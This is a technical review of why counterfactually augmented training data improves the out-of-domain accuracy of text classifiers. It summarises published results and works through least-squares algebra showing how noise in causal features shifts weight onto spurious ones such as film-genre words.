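# Feature noise as an explanation of the gains from counterfactual data augmentation

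## Counterfactual augmentation and the gains to be explained

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It learns from labeled examples and can pick up any regularity that separates them, including some that have nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. Counterfactual data augmentation is meant to prevent this. People rewrite just enough of an example to make the opposite label correct, then add the rewritten copy to the training set. Classifiers trained on the enlarged set sometimes do better on text from other sources, such as product reviews or tweets. One explanation of this improvement assumes that noise distorts the words that matter before they reach the classifier, so training also gives weight to words that merely accompany them.

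### How people make the edits

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the procedure for IMDb film reviews and for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the reviews, the researchers excluded the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers saw each review with its label and had to edit it so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read every revision and rejected roughly 2 percent, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Neither copy passed for 60 reviews, and the researchers kept one copy at random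 for each of the others, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The originals and their edited copies together are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD), and each edited copy is called a revised example.

The workers found many ways to reverse a review's verdict. Some swapped an adjective or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and others put the praise in quotation marks so that it read as sarcasm. Two workers editing the same review often changed different parts of it. For each review, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton divided the number of positions both workers had changed by the number at least one had changed. This ratio averaged 25.5 percent overall, 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 words, and 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. A long review evidently expresses its verdict in several places, and one worker changes only some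 of them.

Adding the revised reviews to the training set stops any word that the editors leave alone from predicting the label by itself. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave "horror" one of its strongest negative weights and "romantic" one of its strongest positive ones, though both words name genres, not opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 training reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. Editors have no reason to change the word, so it also appears in the 100 revised copies, with the labels reversed to 70 positive and 30 negative. The combined set then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label by itself. "Will", "my" and "especially" had also carried large weights in the classifier, and they too stopped being predictive.

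### Terms

"Awful" and "horror" can both lower a classifier's error, and Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton point out that statistics alone gives no reason to use the first and ignore the second. They base the distinction on causality. A causal feature is one that a stable mechanism ties to the label, as either its cause or its direct effect. "Awful" qualifies under either reading. A reader may label the review based on its words, or the reviewer may choose the words to express an opinion, and in both cases the link should hold for reviews of toasters as well as films. A spurious feature, such as "horror", predicts the label in the training data through an association that may change elsewhere.

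Such an association can come from a confounder, a hidden variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Suppose studios with little money make many horror films and also hire weak scriptwriters. The budget then influences both the genre words and the words of judgement in the reviews, and the two correlate although neither affects the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes its dependence on its usual causes. An editor who changes "awful" to "superb" intervenes in this sense, because the new word does not depend on the film's budget. Intervention can also test whether an association is spurious. If an editor replaces "horror" with "romance" in an angry review, the review is still angry, so the association between genre and sentiment is spurious.

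The theory behind the noise explanation concerns ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear fit with the smallest mean squared error on the training data. Let y be the label, coded as +1 or −1, let x₁ measure the words of judgement in a review, and let x₂ measure its genre words. OLS chooses the weights β₁ and β₂ that minimise the average of

(y − β₁x₁ − β₂x₂)².

The further β₂ is from zero, the more the fitted model relies on the spurious feature. Observation noise is random error between a feature's true value and the value the model receives, so the model uses x₁ + ε instead of x₁. For example, a model that counts words gets the wrong sentiment from a review that uses "triumph" sarcastically. One of the neural networks in the 2019 experiments had a vocabulary of only the 20,000 most frequent words, so it received a rare insult as an unknown token.

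In-domain accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly when they come from the same source as the training data, here other IMDb reviews. Out-of-domain accuracy is the share it labels correctly when they come from a different source. Kitchen appliances have no film genre, so a classifier that depends on genre words should be less accurate on appliance reviews than on film reviews.

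### Accuracy on other sources

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) measured the gains using two training sets of equal size, one with 3,400 original reviews and the other with 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revised copies. It trained four kinds of classifier on each set: a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model over word frequencies; Naive Bayes, which also uses word frequencies; a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word in both directions; and BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of general text.

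| Test data | Training data | SVM | Naive Bayes | BiLSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | CAD | 79.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| Amazon reviews | Originals only | 74.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | CAD | 66.8 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 82.8 |
| Twitter | Originals only | 63.1 | 63.7 | 50.7 | 72.6 |
| Yelp reviews | CAD | 85.6 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 86.6 |
| Yelp reviews | Originals only | 81.9 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 84.3 |

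CAD does better in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 percentage points. The amount of data cannot explain the gains, and the CAD set covers only half as many different films and original reviews as the set it is compared with.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. BERT's gain of 10.2 points on Twitter is the largest in the table, but the 2019 paper reported a gain of only 3.6 for the same comparison, with scores of 82.9 with CAD and 79.3 without. Some of the difference is probably because the later test sets, unlike the earlier ones, contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The one exception among the fifteen comparisons from 2019 was a network built on ELMo, an older system of pretrained word representations, which scored 78.4 on Amazon with CAD and 79.1 without.

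### Testing on originals and on revised reviews

Out-of-domain accuracy is only indirect evidence about which words a classifier uses. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton obtained more direct evidence by testing each classifier separately on original reviews and on revised ones, where the unchanged words appear with the opposite label.

| Training data | SVM, originals | SVM, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
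| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews does no better than chance on revised ones, and the SVM trained on revised reviews does not do much better than chance on originals. Training on both recovers most of the lost accuracy. Adding more original reviews helps much less, and an SVM trained on 19,000 of them reaches only 60.9 percent accuracy on revised reviews. With training sets of equal size, CAD slightly lowers accuracy on original reviews, by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT.

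Words like "horror" may not explain the whole drop from 80.0 to 51.0. When the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, trained on what remained and tested on intact reviews, the SVM got 57.8 percent right, Naive Bayes 59.1 and BERT 49.2. The first two scores are above chance, so the untouched words carry some information about the label, but not much. The editors' wording may also contribute to the drop. BERT could tell originals from revised copies 77.3 percent of the time, and Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) found in *CORE* that several words in the human-edited data were unusually strongly tied to one label.

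BERT seems to depend little on spurious words. With 1,700 originals and no edits, it already scores 87.4 and 82.2. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton suggest that its prior training had exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns of IMDb did not hold. Consistent with this, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found no surface pattern that BERT exploited when classifying film-review sentiment. It tested patterns that a language model had proposed as possible predictors of the label, but these were mostly sentiment vocabulary, so the genre words remain untested. If removing spurious words were the only source of the out-of-domain gains, BERT should have gained least. In the 2020 figures, it gained less than the SVM on Amazon and Yelp but far more on Twitter.

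### Later measurements

These results date from 2019 to 2021 and reflect the models of that time. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained on the same human edits again, averaged over ten runs and gave the classifiers without CAD equally large training sets. They tested on Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews. With CAD, average accuracy rose from 85.42 to 86.34 for BERT and from 87.14 to 87.65 for its successor RoBERTa. On Yelp, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for BERT and 1.8 for RoBERTa. BERT gained 1.6 points on Twitter, less than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.7 with CAD. By these measurements, pretrained networks gain less than one point on average and lose accuracy on one of the three original test sources.

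Dixit and colleagues obtained a clearer benefit by adding the 1,700 revised reviews to the full IMDb training set. The scores of their classifier, DeBERTa, another pretrained network, rose from 84.63 to 88.19 percent on SST-2 and from 90.04 to 91.31 percent on Yelp. Adding the same number of ordinary film reviews from Amazon lowered the scores to 73.16 and 84.48 percent. This fall is surprisingly large for 7 percent more data, but it counts against the idea that any extra reviews would have produced the same benefit.

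Results in other settings are mixed. Joshi and He (2021) note this for language inference and question answering in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and edits by language models help only when they are good enough, according to *Macro* (2026). Models still have the weakness that the edits address. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a model that judges opinions about single aspects of a product or service scores 87.2 on the standard test but 62.8 on counterfactual pairs.

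### The noise explanation

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues explain the gains with two claims. The first is that noise in the causal feature makes a model trained on unedited data rely on spurious features. A confounder makes the causal and spurious features correlate. If the features cause the label and the model observes the causal feature exactly, the spurious feature adds no information, and OLS gives it a weight of zero. If the model observes the causal feature with noise, the spurious feature contains some information about the part the noise hides, so OLS gives it a nonzero weight. The second claim is that the edits help because rewriting the words of judgement to flip the label resembles an intervention on the causal feature. This removes the correlation between the label and the spurious feature, so a model trained on the edited data gains nothing from using the spurious feature, even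 if the noise remains.

The two claims need separate evidence. Editing would balance "horror" across the labels regardless of why the classifier used the word, so a gain from CAD supports the second claim but provides little evidence about the first. There is also a gap between the theory and real text, because a classifier usually receives a review's words exactly as written. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on a limited sample represents those words imperfectly, and that this has an effect analogous to observation noise. They call their analysis speculative.

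## A linear model in which the features cause the label

A linear model with four variables is enough to prove that noise in a causal feature shifts weight onto a spurious one. Kaushik and colleagues start from a hidden variable z and define the other three as

x₁ = bz + u₁,  x₂ = cz + u₂,  y = ax₁ + u₃.

Every variable has mean zero, and z and the three u terms are independent and Gaussian. In the film-review example, z is the budget, x₁ the words of judgement, x₂ the genre words and y the sentiment, a continuous score whose sign can stand for the positive or negative label. The budget affects both kinds of words, but only the words of judgement affect the sentiment label, as when an annotator reads a review and then labels it. Kaushik and colleagues also analyse a model in which the label causes the features, and some of the results change in that model.

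### The weights without noise

Least squares uses only the variances and covariances of the data. With two features, the weights that minimise the mean squared error are

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁,y) − Cov(x₁,x₂)·Cov(x₂,y)] / D

β₂ = [Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂,y) − Cov(x₁,x₂)·Cov(x₁,y)] / D

where D = Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁,x₂)².

The definitions of the features give

Var(x₁) = b²·Var(z) + Var(u₁),  Var(x₂) = c²·Var(z) + Var(u₂),  Cov(x₁,x₂) = bc·Var(z).

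The label is a times x₁ plus noise that is unrelated to either feature. Its covariance with x₁ is therefore a·Var(x₁), and its covariance with x₂ is a·Cov(x₁,x₂). With these values, the numerator of β₂ becomes

a·Var(x₁)·Cov(x₁,x₂) − a·Cov(x₁,x₂)·Var(x₁) = 0,

and the numerator of β₁ becomes a·D. The weights are therefore a and 0. Genre words do correlate with the label in this model, but only because they correlate with the words of judgement. Once the fit has the words of judgement exactly, genre words add nothing.

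### The weights with noise

Suppose the model is fitted with x₁ + ε in place of x₁, where ε has variance s and is independent of everything else. The paper's appendix defines the noise this way, but the main text gives it a variance of Var(u₁) + s, which counts Var(u₁) twice and would put weight on x₂ even at s = 0. The weights printed in the main text agree with the appendix, so the error does not affect the result.

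Independent noise leaves all the covariances as they were and changes only one quantity, the variance of the first feature, which rises by s. The denominator becomes D + s·Var(x₂), and the weights become

β₁ = a·D / [D + s·Var(x₂)]

β₂ = a·s·Cov(x₁,x₂) / [D + s·Var(x₂)].

To see why the second weight is no longer zero, let r = D/Var(x₂). This is the part of the variance of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict. The fit in effect estimates the true x₁ by averaging two sources of information,

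r/(r+s) × (the noisy reading of x₁) + s/(r+s) × (the value of x₁ predicted from x₂),

and then multiplies the estimate by a. When the reading is poor, the prediction from x₂ gets a larger share. On data from the same source this is the right thing to do, since it gives the lowest error that any linear fit can reach with these two inputs.

The formula for β₂ also shows that the effect occurs only if the features correlate, which requires z to influence both, and the causal feature is noisy. The variance of u₃ appears in neither weight, so random error in the label does not shift weight to x₂. As s grows without limit, β₁ goes to zero and β₂ goes to a·Cov(x₁,x₂)/Var(x₂), the weight x₂ would get if it were the only feature.

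### A worked example

The numbers in this example and in the calculations based on it are this report's own working, not the paper's. Set a, b, c and the variances of z, u₁, u₂ and u₃ all to 1. Then each feature has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and D = 3. The weights are

β₁ = 3/(3+2s),  β₂ = s/(3+2s).

Without noise they are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, at s = 3 both are one third, and as s goes to infinity they approach 0 and 0.5.

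Noise in the spurious feature has the opposite effect. Keep s = 1 and add independent noise of variance t to x₂. The weights become

β₁ = (3+2t)/(5+3t),  β₂ = 1/(5+3t),

which start at 0.6 and 0.2 and approach 0.667 and 0 as t grows. If x₁ were exact, noise in x₂ would change nothing, because x₂ would already have a weight of zero. Kaushik and colleagues base their later experiments on this contrast, replacing either the marked or the unmarked words with random ones.

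### Intervening on the causal feature

An intervention sets x₁ independently of z. Suppose it draws x₁ from a distribution with the same variance as before, 2, and y follows from the new value. Then x₂ has zero covariance with both x₁ and y. With noise of variance 1 still on x₁, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 2/3 and 0.

This agrees with the paper's statement that a model trained on such data relies only on the causal feature, even a noisy one. But the causal weight is still too small, at 0.667 instead of 1, because intervening breaks the link between the features without reducing the noise. Adding very large noise to x₂ gave the same two weights because in both cases x₂ no longer carries information about x₁.

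Editors pair each review with an edited copy rather than drawing x₁ at random. In the simplest version, the copy replaces x₁ with −x₁, takes its label from the new value, and keeps the same x₂. The covariance between the features is 1 among the originals and −1 among the copies, so it is 0 in the combined set, while the variance of x₁ stays at 2. The combined set therefore gives the same weights as the random intervention.

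Training on the copies alone gives weights of 0.6 and −0.2, so the spurious feature's weight has the wrong sign for original reviews. The SVM trained only on revised reviews behaved like this and was far less accurate on originals. The cancellation is exact only if the edit completely reverses x₁, which is hard to do in a long review.

### When the intervention lowers the error

A smaller spurious weight is only useful if it improves predictions somewhere. The mean squared error of a fit with weights β₁ and β₂ is

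Var(y) − 2β₁·Cov(x₁,y) − 2β₂·Cov(x₂,y) + β₁²·[Var(x₁)+s] + β₂²·Var(x₂) + 2β₁β₂·Cov(x₁,x₂).

For the fit to unedited data at s = 1, the error on data from the training source is 3 − 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.08 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 1.6. If c changes from 1 to −1 at test, both covariances that involve x₂ change sign, and the error becomes 3 − 2.4 + 0.4 + 1.08 + 0.08 − 0.24 = 1.92. In the example, the test source would be one where horror films come mostly from studios with large budgets. Testing on fully revised copies has the same effect, because changing the signs of x₁ and y but not x₂ changes the signs of the same two covariances.

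The table also gives accuracy, counting a prediction as correct when it has the same sign as y. For Gaussian variables, the accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and label. All test data have noise of variance 1 on x₁ and no noise on x₂.

| Training data | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error, same association | Error, reversed | Accuracy, same association | Accuracy, reversed |
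| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.600 | 1.920 | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| Unedited, noise of variance 1 added to x₂ | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.609 | 1.797 | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| Intervention on x₁ | 0.667 | 0 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

The intervention slightly increases error on the training source. It reduces error only when the association changes by a fairly large amount. For a different value of c at test, the error of the unedited fit is 1.72 − 0.16c + 0.04c². As c falls from 1, this error stays below the edited fit's 1.667 until c reaches about 0.37, so the unedited fit would still do better if the genre words lost half their connection to the budget.

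These results agree in direction with the measurements on real reviews, where training on counterfactually augmented data slightly lowered accuracy on original reviews and usually raised it on other data. The sizes of the changes are not comparable, because the choice of 1 for every coefficient was arbitrary.

Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that links between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks, so a model that relies more on causal features may do no better on audiobook reviews.

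Even on appliance reviews, editing would not improve accuracy if genre words never occur in them. In that case x₂ is zero in every review, and the two fits predict 0.6 and 0.667 times the same noisy reading, with errors of 1.68 and 1.667. Their predictions always have the same sign, so both have an accuracy of 73.2 percent. The unedited fit is less accurate on appliances than on films because it no longer has the help of x₂, but edited data would not recover any of that loss. For editing to raise accuracy, spurious words have to occur in the new source and relate to sentiment differently there. Everyday words that the film-review classifier also relied on, such as "will" and "my", seem better candidates for this than "horror".

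### The older statistics of measurement error

Statisticians knew both effects of noise long before counterfactual data augmentation existed. They call the shrinking of the causal weight attenuation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that errors of observation make the observed correlation between two quantities smaller than the true one. In a regression on a single noisy feature, the noise multiplies the weight by Var(x₁)/[Var(x₁)+s], which is 2/3 in the worked example.

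Shrinkage is worse when the regression includes other features correlated with the noisy one. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the shrinkage factor for this case, which depends on the variance left in the noisy feature after regressing it on the others. In the example, that variance is 1.5, so the factor is 1.5/(1.5+1) = 0.6. The intervention raises the causal weight from 0.6 to 0.667 because it makes the features uncorrelated, which returns the factor to its single-feature value. Only measuring x₁ more accurately could raise it further.

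The weight on x₂ corresponds to a familiar problem in observational research. A researcher who wants to know whether x₂ affects y will control for x₁, but if the measure of x₁ is noisy, this removes only part of x₁'s influence, and the rest looks like an effect of x₂. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, examined matched groups, analysis of covariance and partial correlation, which are all methods for removing a confounder's influence. Each method systematically corrects too little when the measure of the confounder is unreliable.

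Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. Hot days increase both, and over 120 days the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, which is still statistically significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40 percent of their variance reflected the true temperature. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream appeared to have an effect of its own 92 percent of the time. In this example temperature causes ice cream sales directly, whereas x₁ and x₂ share a hidden cause. This difference does not affect the least-squares estimates, which depend only on the covariances.

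Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false result becomes more likely as the sample grows, because more data make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. They also found it most likely at moderate reliability, which seems to conflict with a spurious weight that always rises with s. This is partly because they measured the chance of a significant result, which also depends on statistical power. The noise assumed in the other variable matters too. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* lets the two reliabilities differ and concludes that this kind of rise and fall is an artifact. Equal noise can produce one in the worked example, where noise of variance s on both features gives a spurious weight of s/[(1+s)(3+s)], which peaks at about 0.134 near s = 1.7 and then declines.

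*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) derived a similar result for predictions about people. The label depends on hidden features, such as a student's knowledge, and the model is fit to a noisy version of those features together with the student's group. As the noise increases, the fit relies more on the group, even with infinite data and the same noise for everyone. When Khani and Liang added noise to real datasets, the difference in error between groups grew for school grades and crime rates, where the groups had different distributions, but not for law students, whose groups were similar. This is consistent with the formula for β₂, where noise has no effect if the second feature carries no information about the first.

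### From the algebra to text

All of this assumes that something corrupts x₁ before it reaches the model. For review text, the noise explanation depends on Kaushik and colleagues' analogy between observation noise and the imperfect representation a network learns from a limited sample.

The analogy is plausible for a word like "triumph" used sarcastically. A network trained on too few sarcastic reviews will treat the word as praise, so its internal measure of the reviewer's judgement will be wrong. Genre words can help compensate for such errors. But the algebra carries over only if representation error resembles ε in several respects, and it is not obvious that it does.

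One of these is independence. In the worked example with s = 1, suppose the error has a covariance of 0.5 with x₂ but is unrelated to x₁ and y. The numerator of β₂ is then 3 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = 0, so the fit gives the spurious feature no weight, although the noise is as large as before. A higher covariance makes the weight negative. Errors in a learned representation could easily be related to genre, for instance if a network overrates the praise in romance reviews. A network will probably also represent genre words imperfectly, and noise in that representation lowers the spurious weight.

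Sample size raises a different difficulty, because the bias from observation noise does not go away with more data. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) confirms this for deep networks that estimate the effect of an image while controlling for other variables. The bias shrank as the sample grew when the controls were exact, but levelled off when they were noisy. Error from training on a finite sample, however, should shrink as the sample grows, and the reliance on spurious features should shrink with it.

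The 2019 accuracy figures show little sign of that. With 1,700 original reviews for training, the SVM scored 29.0 points lower on revised reviews than on originals, and with 19,000 it still scored 26.9 points lower. The corresponding gaps for BERT were 5.2 and 4.9 points. This looks more like a fixed error than one that more data would remove. The evidence is weak, though, because revised reviews differ from originals in other ways, and BERT learned most of its representation in pretraining, which was the same in both cases.

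The SVM also fits the analogy poorly because it takes word frequencies as input and has no learned representation, yet it had by far the larger gap. Word frequencies lose information about judgement because they ignore word order, and therefore much of negation and sarcasm. This loss would be noise of a kind, but it would persist at any sample size because it comes from the input format rather than from a limited sample.

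Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its sample, is another possible source. Khani and Liang mention its known connection to feature noise. In the linear model, adding k(β₁² + β₂²) to the mean squared error has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance k to both features. With k = 1 and no noise, the weights in the worked example are 0.625 and 0.125. A linear SVM normally has a penalty of this form, although its loss is not squared error. A classifier can therefore put weight on genre words even when it receives every word correctly, and the weight alone is not enough to tell whether it comes from noise or the penalty.

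Separating these possibilities would require measuring the noise. Researchers would need the classifier's own estimate of x₁ for each review and a value of x₁ that does not come from the classifier, such as readers' ratings of how favourable the words of judgement are. For a neural network, they could obtain the classifier's estimate by fitting a linear regression from its internal activations to the ratings on some reviews and applying it to others. The difference between this estimate and the rating, corrected for disagreement among the readers, would estimate ε. Researchers could then use the variance of ε and its covariances with x₁, x₂ and y to predict the weight on the genre words. They could test whether this prediction matches how far the classifier's output moves when only the genre words change, and whether the output moves further in classifiers with noisier estimates.

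An easier method compares two networks trained on separate samples. If their errors are independent, the covariance between their readings estimates the variance of the true x₁, and the remaining variance in each network's readings is noise. But the networks may share errors, such as scoring sarcastic praise as positive. The method would count these errors as signal and so underestimate s.

Kaushik and colleagues replace words with random ones. This tests how a classifier responds to added noise, but doesn't measure how much noise was already present.

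## A linear model in which the label causes the features

In the first linear model, the features cause the label, as when an annotator reads a finished review and then labels it. But a reviewer usually likes or dislikes the film first, and that opinion produces the words. Kaushik and colleagues also analyse this case, in which the label causes the features. Least squares then gives weight to genre words even when the model receives every word of judgement without noise.

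### Which comes first

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction task causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats whichever of the text and label came first as the cause, provided that someone produced the other from it. The paper classifies predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal. Predicting the intent behind a message is anticausal if the author stated the intent before writing, and causal if other people annotated the message afterwards.

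IMDb labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so this rule favours the anticausal reading. The revised reviews fit that reading even better, because the workers received the target label and then wrote text to match it.

Some reviewers may settle on a rating only as they write. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these reviews from those in which the opinion came first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence. If the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they counted it as a conclusion drawn from the text. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they counted it as an opinion that came first, because people's memories of an experience depend heavily on its peak and its end. By this measure, the opinion came first in 44 percent of Yelp reviews, 46 percent of Amazon reviews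 and 61 percent of app reviews. But the method puts every review in one group or the other, so an uninformative measure would also produce a split near one half. Lyu and colleagues had no reviews of known direction to check the method against, and the direction for real reviews remains unsettled.

### The weights

The second model adds a hidden variable q beside the label. In the film example, z is again the budget, y is the reviewer's opinion, and q is how much of a horror film the film is. The letters a, b and c take new roles:

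q = az + u₃,  y = bz + u₄,  x₁ = dy + u₁,  x₂ = cq + u₂.

The opinion produces the words of judgement x₁, and the genre produces the genre words x₂. The two kinds of words correlate only because the budget influences both opinion and genre. The term u₁ now stands for everything besides the opinion that affects the words of judgement. For example, one person may call a film "fine" while another who liked it equally calls it "a masterpiece".

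The covariances follow from the definitions:

Cov(x₂,y) = abc·Var(z),  Cov(x₁,y) = d·Var(y),  Cov(x₁,x₂) = d·Cov(x₂,y).

In the general formula for β₂, the numerator is Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂,y) − Cov(x₁,x₂)·Cov(x₁,y), which becomes

Cov(x₂,y)·[Var(x₁) − d²·Var(y)] = Cov(x₂,y)·Var(u₁).

In the first model the corresponding terms cancelled. Here they leave Var(u₁), so the spurious weight is zero only if the genre words are unrelated to the label or the opinion fixes the words of judgement completely. With G = Var(x₂)·Var(y) − Cov(x₂,y)², the weights are

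β₁ = d·G / [d²·G + Var(u₁)·Var(x₂)]

β₂ = Var(u₁)·Cov(x₂,y) / [d²·G + Var(u₁)·Var(x₂)].

(One line of the paper's appendix has Var(z) in the denominator where it should have Var(z)², but the simplified formulas after it are correct.)

Kaushik and colleagues leave the weights in general form. If every coefficient and noise variance is set to 1, then Var(y) = 2, Var(x₁) = Var(x₂) = 3, Cov(x₁,y) = 2 and Cov(x₂,y) = Cov(x₁,x₂) = 1. The weights are then 5/8 for x₁ and 1/8 for x₂.

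Observation noise of variance s on x₁ has exactly the same effect as a larger u₁. Replacing Var(u₁) with Var(u₁) + s changes the weights to

β₁ = 5/(8+3s),  β₂ = (1+s)/(8+3s).

The spurious weight is 0.125 without noise, rises to 0.182 when the noise variance s is 1, and approaches one third as s grows. Doubling the weight to 0.25 requires s = 4, four times the variance of u₁. Noise therefore increases the model's reliance on the spurious feature, but the model relies on it even without noise.

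The second model does not need the analogy between imperfect representations and observation noise. In it, even a word-count SVM with a perfect record of the text would use "horror", because words of judgement are an imperfect guide to what the reviewer thought.

Better classifiers would affect s and u₁ differently, even if one calls u₁ a kind of noise and so keeps the noise explanation. More training data or a better pretrained network might reduce s, but reviewers would still choose different words for the same opinion. In the example, the spurious weight would fall towards 0.125 but no lower. That would fit the SVM's nearly constant deficit on revised reviews as its training set grew, although the limits of word counts could explain this equally well.

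Noise on the genre words also behaves differently in the two models. With noise of variance t on x₂ and none on x₁, the weights become

β₁ = (5+2t)/(8+3t),  β₂ = 1/(8+3t),

so the causal weight rises from 0.625 towards 0.667 and the spurious weight falls towards zero. In the first model, noise on x₂ changed nothing unless x₁ was already noisy.

### Editing as an intervention on the label

In the first model, the editor intervened on the words, and the label changed as a result. Here, Kaushik and colleagues treat the experimenter as intervening on the label and the editor as simulating the result, by writing the review that the same person would have written if they had held the opposite opinion of the same film. The budget, the genre and the genre words stay the same.

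The simplest version changes y to −y and x₁ from dy + u₁ to −dy + u₁. In the example, Cov(x₂,y) and Cov(x₁,x₂) are both 1 in the originals and −1 in the copies, so both are 0 in the combined set. Cov(x₁,y) and Var(x₁) are still 2 and 3, so the weights are 2/3 on x₁ and 0 on x₂.

Keeping u₁ fixed is hard for an editor. If a reviewer praises everything effusively, the edit should produce an unusually mild negative review, but the editor has only one review from which to infer the habit. This difficulty does not matter for least squares. If the editor instead mirrors the words of judgement, so that u₁ also changes sign, all the covariances stay the same, and so do the weights.

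*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) also uses the film-genre case. The paper's goal is predictions that would not change if an irrelevant attribute, such as genre, had been different. In its example, genre and rating could become correlated through confounding, if fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, or through selection, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films attract that many. The model above has only a confounder, but its formula for β₂ also covers selection on opinion and genre, because the numerator depends on the covariance between genre words and label, regardless of its source.

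Veitch and colleagues also show what condition a classifier that ignores genre should meet on unedited data. If the label causes the text, its predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same label. They can still vary with genre overall, since horror reviews should get lower predictions if reviewers like horror films less. In the worked example, the edited fit's prediction has a covariance of 0.67 with the genre words across all reviews and zero among reviews with the same y, compared with 0.31 at fixed y for the unedited fit. Comparing average predictions for horror and romance without matching on the rating could therefore make a sound classifier look biased. If the text instead causes the label and a confounder links label and genre, the predictions must be independent of genre overall. Imposing the wrong condition can throw away useful information.

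### Two classes

Real labels take two values, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* uses a model that respects this. Joshi and He draw the label y as +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then draw each feature from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the label:

x₁ given y has mean yμ₁ and variance σ₁²,  x₂ given y has mean yμ₂ and variance σ₂².

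The model allows many features of each kind, but one of each is enough to show how it works. It has no budget and no q. The spurious feature's association with the label is just μ₂, which may differ in a new source, while μ₁ stays the same. Joshi and He chose to have the label cause the features because they think most data for sentiment analysis and language inference arises this way.

With all means and variances equal to 1, each feature has a variance of 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the Gaussian) and a covariance of 1 with both the label and the other feature. Both weights are therefore (2 × 1 − 1 × 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. The two features are interchangeable in the training data, so no number of unedited examples from this one source could show which is spurious. Adding noise of variance s to x₁ gives the spurious feature, x₂, the larger weight. The weights become 1/(3+2s) on x₁ and (1+s)/(3+2s)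 on x₂, or 0.2 and 0.4 at s = 1.

The editor's knowledge of which words express the opinion breaks the tie the other way. Joshi and He represent an edit as a shift of the features and choose the shift of x₁ that best fits the opposite label, which is −2yμ₁. (Their printed criterion, the probability of the new label given the text, would keep rising with ever larger shifts. The value they give follows if one maximises the probability of the text given the new label.)

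Write an original as x₁ = yμ₁ + e₁ and x₂ = yμ₂ + e₂, and let y′ = −y be the new label. The edited copy has

x₁ = yμ₁ + e₁ − 2yμ₁ = y′μ₁ + e₁,  x₂ = yμ₂ + e₂ = −y′μ₂ + e₂.

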